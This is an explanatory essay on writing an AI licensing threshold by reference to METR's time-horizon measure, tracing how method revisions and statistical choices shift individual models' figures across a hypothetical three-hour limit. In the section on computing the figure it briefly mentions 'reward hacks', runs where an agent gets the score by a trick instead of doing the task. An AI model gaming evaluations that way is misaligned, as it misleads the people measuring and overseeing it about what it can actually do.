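# Incorporating an outside evaluator's AI measurement method into law by reference

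## What a time horizon is and what it means to incorporate a document by reference

Laws on technical subjects often rely on documents that no lawmaker wrote. A building code, for example, may require wiring to meet an electrical association's standard, so an electrician has to read the standard to know what the code requires. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A legislature that wants stricter rules for more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models needs a measure of capability, and it could incorporate one of the several that private organisations already publish. One of the best known is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR calculates for leading models by a method it has revised more than once since 2025. When a legal duty depends on such a measure, a revision can change who owes the duty, but a law that keeps the old method may end up relying on a test that its own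 author has abandoned.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. It publishes time horizons and also conducts assessments inside AI companies, such as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How METR computes the figure

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. "Agent" here means an AI model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps during a test. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure for METR in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

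The work starts with a task suite, the set of tasks used to test the agent. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

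To get those times, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times), which gives a single very slow run less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's or researcher's estimate. It did so for 21 tasks in the original suite and, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), for 29% of the 228 tasks in the revised suite of January 2026.

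The agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Before the count is final, reviewers look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got the score by a trick instead of doing the task, and change the scores where they see fit.

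The last step is statistical. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* the agent's probability of success, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number *a* reflects how able the agent is on the shortest tasks, and *b* is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the two chances are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Writing *h* for the task length at that point gives 0 = *a* − *b* · log₂(*h*), and so

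log₂(*h*) = *a* / *b*

If an invented agent has *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 0.6, with time counted in minutes, then log₂(*h*) is 7.5 and its 50% horizon, *h*, is about 181 minutes, or just over three hours. The same curve gives this agent a 77% chance on a 45-minute task and a 23% chance on a 12-hour one. It also gives horizons for other probabilities. For 80%, the log-odds must be about 1.39, which shortens the horizon to about 36 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A law that said "time horizon" without a percentage would therefore leave the horizon's length ambiguous by a factor of about five.

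### What the figure does not measure

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, described the time horizon in a METR note of January 2026 as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. METR states on its results page that a three-hour time horizon does not mean the AI can work unsupervised for three hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The formula does not include the agent's own working time. Completing many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon either, because METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A legislator who wanted to cover systems that run alone for long stretches would need some other measure.

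The human in the definition is also someone competent but new to the work. In an experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. A task rated at three hours on METR's scale may therefore take well under an hour for someone who knows the project.

The 50% success rate reflects both how often an agent succeeds when it repeats a task and how many tasks it can do at all. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

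The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out that the chart of time horizons does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. A licensing rule based on the chart would use skill at software tasks as a proxy for the danger the legislature had in mind.

### Static and dynamic references

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a law by naming it instead of reprinting it. In US federal regulations, the incorporated material counts as if the regulation set it out in full, according to Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*. Bremer counted more than 9,500 incorporations of standards in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules. The office that oversees the collection guessed that it would be six or seven times as long if it included the full text of everything it incorporates.

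A static reference points to one fixed edition of the outside document. The rule's content stays the same until the lawmaker updates it, which may take a long time. Bremer gives the example of the US workplace safety agency, whose regulations in 2012 still referred to crane standards from the 1960s, although the cranes on the market were likely to follow newer ones. A dynamic reference also covers later revisions of the document. The rule then changes without any action by the lawmaker, which gives the document's author the power to change what the rule requires. US federal agencies must name a specific version, so they can use only static references.

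Bremer also draws on a distinction in federal policy between a technical standard, which concerns things like a product's size, strength or performance, and a regulatory standard, which sets the goal. Agencies may borrow technical standards but should write regulatory ones themselves. For an AI licence, the legislature would set the limit in hours and METR would supply the method of measurement. This division holds only if the method keeps giving the same result for the same model. If new tasks raise a model's measured time horizon from two and a half hours to four, a three-hour limit becomes stricter even though its wording hasn't changed.

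### The example clause

The following clause is invented. It comes from no statute or bill, and its threshold of three hours has no special significance. In its static form it reads:

> A developer must hold a licence before releasing an AI model whose 50% time horizon is three hours or more under the method METR published on 29 January 2026.

The dynamic form changes only the ending:

> A developer must hold a licence before releasing an AI model whose 50% time horizon is three hours or more under METR's method, as METR may revise it from time to time.

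The static form uses the date of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or TH1.1, which enlarged the original suite (TH1) from 170 to 228 tasks and changed the figures for models that METR had already measured. Even with a fixed date, it is unclear whether "METR's method" on 29 January includes a penalty that METR's software applied until 3 March 2026. The penalty flattened the fitted curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls it a mistake and reports that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

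The dynamic clause adopts the correction immediately, along with every later change. METR makes such changes for research reasons, mainly because models become too capable for the existing tests. Soon after TH1.1 appeared, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it, and said METR would have to design longer tasks. Those tasks came in November 2026 with TH2, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

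The update also covered tasks that a computer can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them, and the researchers considered none of them useful. If METR counted such exercises towards the time horizon, then under the dynamic clause its employees' opinions would help decide who needs a licence.

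### A method, a suite or a figure

Both forms of the clause refer to "METR's method", by which a drafter could mean the procedure described in METR's papers, the tasks in its test suite, or the figure it publishes for a particular model. The choice determines who makes the decisions in measuring a model.

| Decision | Law names the written method | Law names the test suite | Law names METR's published figure |
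|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count | Whoever runs the test | The law | METR |
| How long each task takes a human | Whoever runs the test, following the method's rule | The law, if it also adopts the recorded times | METR |
| Which scaffold and computing budget the agent gets | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | METR |
| Which suspicious runs count as failures | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | METR |
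| Which curve to fit | The law | Whoever runs the test | METR |
| Whether to test a given model | The law or a regulator | The law or a regulator, if METR shares its private tasks | METR |

A written method leaves open the most important decision, which is what tasks to use. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so the formula alone doesn't produce a number. Kwa reported that when METR applied the same procedure to tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A model with a three-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of two to five minutes on the screen tasks, and both results would follow the written method.

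Company data support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside their own companies with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% reliability, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a different capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A developer who could choose the tasks could probably choose whether its model's measured horizon fell above or below the three-hour threshold.

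Naming the suite closes that gap but leaves smaller ones. Someone still has to choose the scaffold, which METR does for each model after trials on a separate set of practice tasks. The larger problem is that most of the suite is secret. METR has published its analysis code and raw data, but only 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, and it asks AI developers not to train on the published ones. A law that incorporated the suite would give legal force to tests that regulated companies mostly could not read and a regulator could not run without METR's help. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This matters little for the example clause, because a model near 16 hours would be far above its threshold, but it would make a threshold of, say, 40 hours unworkable.

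A reference to the published figure is the simplest to apply, because anyone can look the number up, but it leaves everything to METR, including whether a number exists. METR says it has limited capacity and cannot promise to cover every notable model. In May 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, from three of the leading developers, as having no time horizon yet. A measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's policy is to publish once a model is public. The example clause requires a licence before release, when there would normally be no published figure.

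When a figure does exist, it has a margin of error. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the "true" value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Neither form of the example clause specifies which of METR's numbers counts, so Opus 4.5 needs a licence if the central estimate is used but not if the lower bound is.

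## How the reported figures moved when the methodology was revised

The best evidence of how a revision affects the figures comes from models that METR has measured twice. The model is the same both times, so any change in its figure comes from the new method or from chance differences between runs. METR has changed the basis of its estimates at least three times since March 2025. It enlarged the task suite in January 2026, corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 and added much longer tasks in November 2026.

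### The January 2026 re-measurements

METR created the 228 tasks of TH1.1 by starting with the 170 tasks of TH1, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. The added tasks all came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that had already supplied part of TH1, and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the first version. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that an agent could easily score well on by using a trick. METR changed the human time for 26 tasks, which moves a task along the length scale even if every AI performs the same on it as before. Only 102 tasks were unchanged, so more than half of TH1.1 was new or altered.

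METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It published new estimates for 14 models. The table gives seven of them, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in the last two columns. The GPT models and o3 come from OpenAI, and the Claude models come from Anthropic.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | TH1 interval | TH1.1 interval |
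|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

The seven models kept their order, but the ratios between their horizons changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was twice GPT-5's on TH1 but only one and a half times as long on TH1.1. A rule covering the three highest-scoring of these seven models would have covered the same three both times, but a rule with a limit in hours might have covered different models. No single factor converts the old figures into the new ones, because the horizons of the old GPT-4 versions fell while those of all the newer models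 rose.

The same pattern made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on TH1 and every 131 days on TH1.1. The two calculations use mostly the same models. For the trend since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days in both versions, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both versions use the TH1 figures for those models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better and worth the "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That trade is reasonable for research, but in a law, three hours on TH1 and three hours on TH1.1 would be limits on slightly different things, even though the clause uses the same words for both.

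The revision made the estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The gain comes mainly from long tasks, since METR raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the rest. The intervals don't account for errors in those estimates, so they probably make the improvement look larger than it is.

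### New tasks or new software

To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The results below are in minutes. The last figure for Opus 4.5 is its TH1.1 estimate, which has no Vivaria counterpart.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
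|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. For o3, the new tasks raised the figure whichever software METR used, while the new software lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. METR concluded that most of the revision comes from the tasks and from random noise in the runs, and relatively little from the software. On the new tasks, the old and new software gave figures within three minutes of each other for all three models, which fits that conclusion.

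Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34%, from 122 minutes to 164, when only the software changed. METR compared scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. The rise for Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be mostly chance. If so, running the same tests again can move a model's horizon by a third, which would worry a developer whose model was just under a legal limit.

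METR left GPT-5 out of both comparisons. The published figures don't show how much of its 76-minute rise came from changes to the tasks, changes to the software, or chance, though the results for other models suggest that the task changes caused most of it.

### GPT-5 and the three-hour limit

If the dynamic form of the example clause had been in force since 2025, GPT-5 would have been below the 180-minute limit on 28 January 2026, with a horizon of 138 minutes, and above it the next day, at 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. A static clause tied to METR's original method would have kept GPT-5 at 138 minutes indefinitely, while the static form of the example clause, which names the January method, puts it at 214.

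Both of GPT-5's confidence intervals include 180 minutes, so it is uncertain after either measurement which side of the limit the model falls on. GPT-5's crossing also depends on the clause using METR's central estimate. If the clause used the lower end of the interval, GPT-5 would be below three hours both times, at 68 and then 117 minutes. If it used the upper end, GPT-5 would be above three hours both times, but o3 would cross the limit, going from 165 minutes to 201. Using either end instead of the central estimate would therefore change which model the revision affects, but would not reliably prevent a crossing.

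The example clause requires a licence "before releasing" a model, so the drafter would also have to say what counts as a release. METR first listed GPT-5 in August 2025, almost six months before the revision. A court could read the duty as fixed on the date of first release, in which case the new figure would change nothing for GPT-5. It could also treat each later offer of the model to customers as a release, and OpenAI would then need a licence for a product already in use.

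Even the current figure can be hard to identify. METR's results page offers both versions and marks TH1.1 as current, but its explanatory text continued to give GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the TH1 result. A reader relying on that text would conclude that GPT-5 was under the limit.

### Models without a new figure

METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. It left out some of the other 19 because they were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold. It left out others because they were far from the leading models when released, so new figures were unlikely to affect the trend.

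That last reason suits a study of the frontier, but a legal limit can lie below the frontier. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of over five hours, and METR had no new figure for the models just below a three-hour limit. On TH1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was at 173 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122, Claude Opus 4.1 at 114 and Grok 4 at 109. A 4% rise would have brought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the limit, and every recent model in the table above rose by at least 7%.

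The dynamic clause refers to METR's method as revised, but its wording leaves unclear what happens to a model that METR hasn't measured with the revised method. On one reading, the old figure stands until METR replaces it. On 29 January that would have required a licence for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the latter had scored higher when METR measured both on the same tasks. On another reading, a model without a current figure has no time horizon in law and needs no licence. The revision would then have exempted any model that had been above the limit and that METR didn't re-measure. There was no such model, because only Opus 4.5 had been above three hours on TH1, and METR re-measured it.

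A third reading would require the developer or a regulator to run the new tests. That avoids the gap, but most of the tasks are secret, so it would work only with METR's cooperation. For a withdrawn model, the developer would have to cooperate too.

METR faced a small version of the same problem in its own work. It ran the new tasks on GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview in the old software because OpenAI was about to withdraw both models. It also used TH1 figures for the early part of its trend. Both choices are sensible when fitting a line through many points, since one slightly inconsistent point makes little difference, but a licensing decision would depend entirely on the figure for a single model.

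METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max back on 3 February, five days after TH1.1 appeared, but its March analysis of the models measured on TH1.1 still did not include Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. By October, the 228-task data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed covered 26 AIs.

### The correction of 3 March 2026

Next, on 3 March 2026, METR almost entirely removed the penalty that had flattened its success curves. The change involved no new tasks or tests. METR's software had fitted each model's success curve by looking for the one that best matched the results, after subtracting points for steepness. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fitted curve from following noise in the data.

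The flattening had made the horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short. A strong model was tested on few tasks longer than its horizon, so the data mostly determine the upper part of its curve, where it usually succeeds. A flatter curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the data mostly determine the lower part, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The horizons of models in between changed less.

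The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model. METR added it to the results page on 20 February 2026, with a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes. The correction lowered this to 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of 17%. The 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes, judging by METR's later calculations. If a law had required a licence for models with a 50% horizon above twelve hours, Opus 4.6 would have needed one for 11 days, until the correction put it one minute below the limit.

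For the three-hour clause, a cut of up to 20% matters only for models measured at between 180 and 225 minutes. GPT-5 was at 214, so a 16% cut would have brought it back under the limit five weeks after the January revision put it over. It probably did not fall that far, since the largest reductions affected the strongest models, but a developer in that position would have had to wait for METR's recalculation to know.

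A correction of this kind is easier for the law to accommodate in one respect, because METR could recalculate every model's figure from results it already had, so no model kept an old figure because it lacked new tests. The case for accepting the correction is also stronger, because the March revision fixed a calculation error, which few legislators would want to keep in force, whereas the January revision changed what METR was measuring. The example clause treats the two revisions alike in either form. The dynamic form adopts both, and a static clause tied to METR's 2025 method excludes both.

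### Why the figures became unreliable above 16 hours

The test was also nearly too easy to measure Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gave the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and wrote that it was really hard to tell different levels of capability apart in that range. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the length of its longest task. Estimating where a model's success rate drops requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest models were failing fewer and fewer tasks.

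A few tasks can determine a model's result. When METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks, most changed by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded its successes on the five TH1.1 tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

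On 8 May 2026, less than four months after TH1.1, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. In January, a legislature that wanted to cover only future models might have set its limit at 16 hours, three times Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. By May, the static form of such a law would have relied on a test that couldn't reliably show whether a model had passed the limit.

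The three-hour clause avoids this trouble, but with a doubling time of 131 days, a limit that only the best models exceed in one year will cover many ordinary ones in the next. Raising the limit to keep up would bring it into the range where TH1.1 stops working, so a legislature that wants to regulate only the frontier would eventually need a newer suite.

### The November 2026 update

TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, extended the range. Newsroom America reported that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is two and a half times the task length at which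 METR had stopped trusting TH1.1.

GPT-6 Astra would need a licence under the example clause on any version of the method. Only older or smaller models with horizons near three hours could change status, and the effect of longer tasks on those models depends on how METR combines the new tasks with the old ones. If METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, even tasks that a model cannot complete can affect its horizon. The invented agent from the explanation of the formula, with *a* = 4.5, *b* = 0.6 and a horizon of 181 minutes, has about a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task, according to its curve. If it then failed every such task, the new curve would have to drop faster, and the 50% point would normally move to a shorter task length. A model one minute over the limit could therefore fall below it because METR had added tasks more than ten times as long as the limit.

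METR could avoid this by keeping the long tasks separate, or by using them only for models too capable for the old suite to measure. Existing figures near three hours would then not change. But "METR's method, as METR may revise it" would cover two suites, and the clause would have to specify which one applies to each model. Running the new tasks only on recent models would also recreate January's gap, with some models on the new scale and others on the old.

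Longer tasks are also harder to time, because a single human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a week of a skilled person's paid work. METR had already estimated, rather than measured, the length of most of its eight-hour tasks. The higher a law sets its limit, the more likely it is to rely on estimated task lengths.

Some results on the open-ended tasks are not measured in hours, which raises a different problem. Newsroom America reported that METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing AI evaluations, and newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is a considerable improvement at work close to AI research, but a limit of three hours, or of 300, would not reflect it unless METR found a way to convert such ratings into task lengths. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult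 to establish.

### Trends and single models

Across these revisions, METR's general finding that time horizons grow exponentially held up much better than its figures for particular models. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is less of a problem for researchers studying how fast AI is improving than for a licensing authority, which has to decide about one model at a time and so depends on the less stable figures.

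A revision can move a model across a three-hour limit, as it did with GPT-5. The before-and-after figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the table covers seven models, METR chose which ones to retest for its own purposes, and only GPT-5 started within an hour of the limit.

We also can't tell from these figures which version is closer to the truth. TH1.1 has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones, which is a good reason to prefer it, but we have no independent measurement of GPT-5's horizon to check 138 or 214 minutes against. Even agreement between the versions would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because they share 102 tasks and the human times for them. If those times are wrong, both versions are wrong in the same direction.

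## How much the figures depend on statistical choices

A developer could dispute its model's time horizon without running new tests. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so a statistician can reanalyze the same runs with different but defensible choices and get another number. Several people, including one working with METR, have done so by changing the fitted curve, the treatment of the human times, or the definition of the horizon.

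### The shape of the success curve

METR's logistic curve implies that an agent almost never fails a very short task, but real agents occasionally do. The fit can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested this in METR's March 2026 note on its correction of the penalty mistake. He changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite. Under a law with a ten-hour limit, a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by making its model more reliable at short tasks.

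Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. Some allowed a small chance of failure on any task, some used curves of a different shape, and some followed the observed success rates without a fixed formula. The estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

Barry tested which version predicts best by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and checking its predictions on the family left out. The best version uses the same slope, *b*, for every AI and lets only the ability term, *a*, differ. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that this shared slope outperforms METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 30% shorter than METR's published figure.

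The table compares this with other results from Barry's note. The entries marked "about" in the shared-slope and private-task rows follow from percentages Barry gives.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
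| Adjustment for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Barry defends the published figures by arguing that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the confidence intervals. The lowest 50% figure here is only just inside, since Cotra put the bottom of the interval at 5.3 hours. Barry's point is somewhat reassuring for a researcher, but it would be little use to a licensing authority with an eight-hour limit, because half of these analyses put Opus 4.6 above the limit and half below. With the example clause's three-hour limit, all six give the same result.

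### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs by replacing log₂(*t*) with a flexible function of it:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂(*t*))

The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can never slope downwards and is the same for all the AIs. If METR's assumption were exactly right, *f* would be a straight line. It turned out close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. An AI therefore has to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although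 both are tenfold increases.

The other model comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. It gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, a model like METR's would predict the same result on every run for about 60% of AI-task pairs. The actual share was 83%, so running one task six times gives much less information than running six different tasks.

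Both models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the success curves were nearly the same as the simpler version's. A ten-minute limit would therefore have been a poor choice, because small differences in ability produce large differences in the horizon there. The three-hour limit is well above the range where this happens, but an equivalent limit at 80% success might not be. It would fall between 30 and 45 minutes, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter.

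Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than the current ones should continue the nearly straight line. There could be another flat stretch at 50 or 100 hours, and fitting only a straight line would not reveal it. If a law relied on TH2's longer tasks, equal steps in hours might again represent very unequal steps in ability.

### Uncertain human times

All of these curves treat the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The experts' estimates matter because 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable measured time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task the writer had contributed and 10 hours for the hard version.

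Random errors of this size make the horizons of the strongest models too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested that the horizon for Opus 4.6 should be 25 to 40% shorter, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, which include most of those with horizons near three hours, the noise had little effect on the 50% horizon.

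Counting failed human attempts would move the figures in the opposite direction. METR times only successful attempts, so a professional who gives up after five hours has no effect on the recorded length of the task. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Kwa also concedes that using survival analysis instead would make the measured task lengths longer. Medical researchers use this method for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Here, it would treat the five-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than five hours.

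ErnestScribbler calculated in November 2026 that counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. With a 28% increase, any model that METR puts between 141 and 180 minutes would then need a licence under the example clause, and with a 47% increase, so would a model at 123 minutes. Which treatment is better depends on why people gave up. METR is right to ignore failed attempts if people ran out of patience or had trouble with the software, but if they found the task too hard, leaving those attempts out makes the task look shorter than it is.

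The figures also depend on the choice of average. By Kwa's account, an ordinary mean of the successful times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean METR uses. Kwa calls these choices judgement calls and says the important thing was to be consistent. Consistency is a fair standard for a law too, provided the legislature chose its limit by looking at METR's figures. "Three hours" would then mean three hours on METR's scale, and a convention that makes every figure 20% too low would do no harm as long as it never changed. But if the legislature chose three hours because of what a person can do in that time, the 20% understatement would be a real problem.

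ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals for individual models by 14%. The growth trend hardly changed, but the doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the others. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

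### Horizons at 80% and above

Horizons for success rates above 50% are less reliable, though a legislator might well find 50% an odd standard and prefer a rate that a business would accept. METR's curve has only two parameters, *a* and *b*, so its 80% horizon is calculated from the same values as its 50% horizon rather than measured separately. In the invented example from the explanation of the formula, the 50% horizon was 181 minutes, the slope was 0.6, and the 80% horizon was 36 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes if the slope were 0.5, and 46 if it were 0.7.

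Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The argument depends on whether "80% success on one-hour tasks" means an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of typical difficulty or on one picked at random. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on the typical reading and 0.8 minutes on the random one, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

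Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that the random reading is the right one, but that METR's method already comes close to it because METR fits the curve to every run on every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the typical one, but did not accept that it matched the random one. Barry had also built a similar model, which gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that they disagreed because Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates how much tasks vary.

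Nguyen and Fithian's later work supports METR on this point. Their item-response model averages over tasks of different difficulty, as Moss recommends, and its curves for the strongest AIs still nearly match the simple logistic ones. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Even so, the 80% horizon is a weak basis for a legal limit because estimates of it vary widely. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes with Moss's estimates of 110 and 5 minutes.

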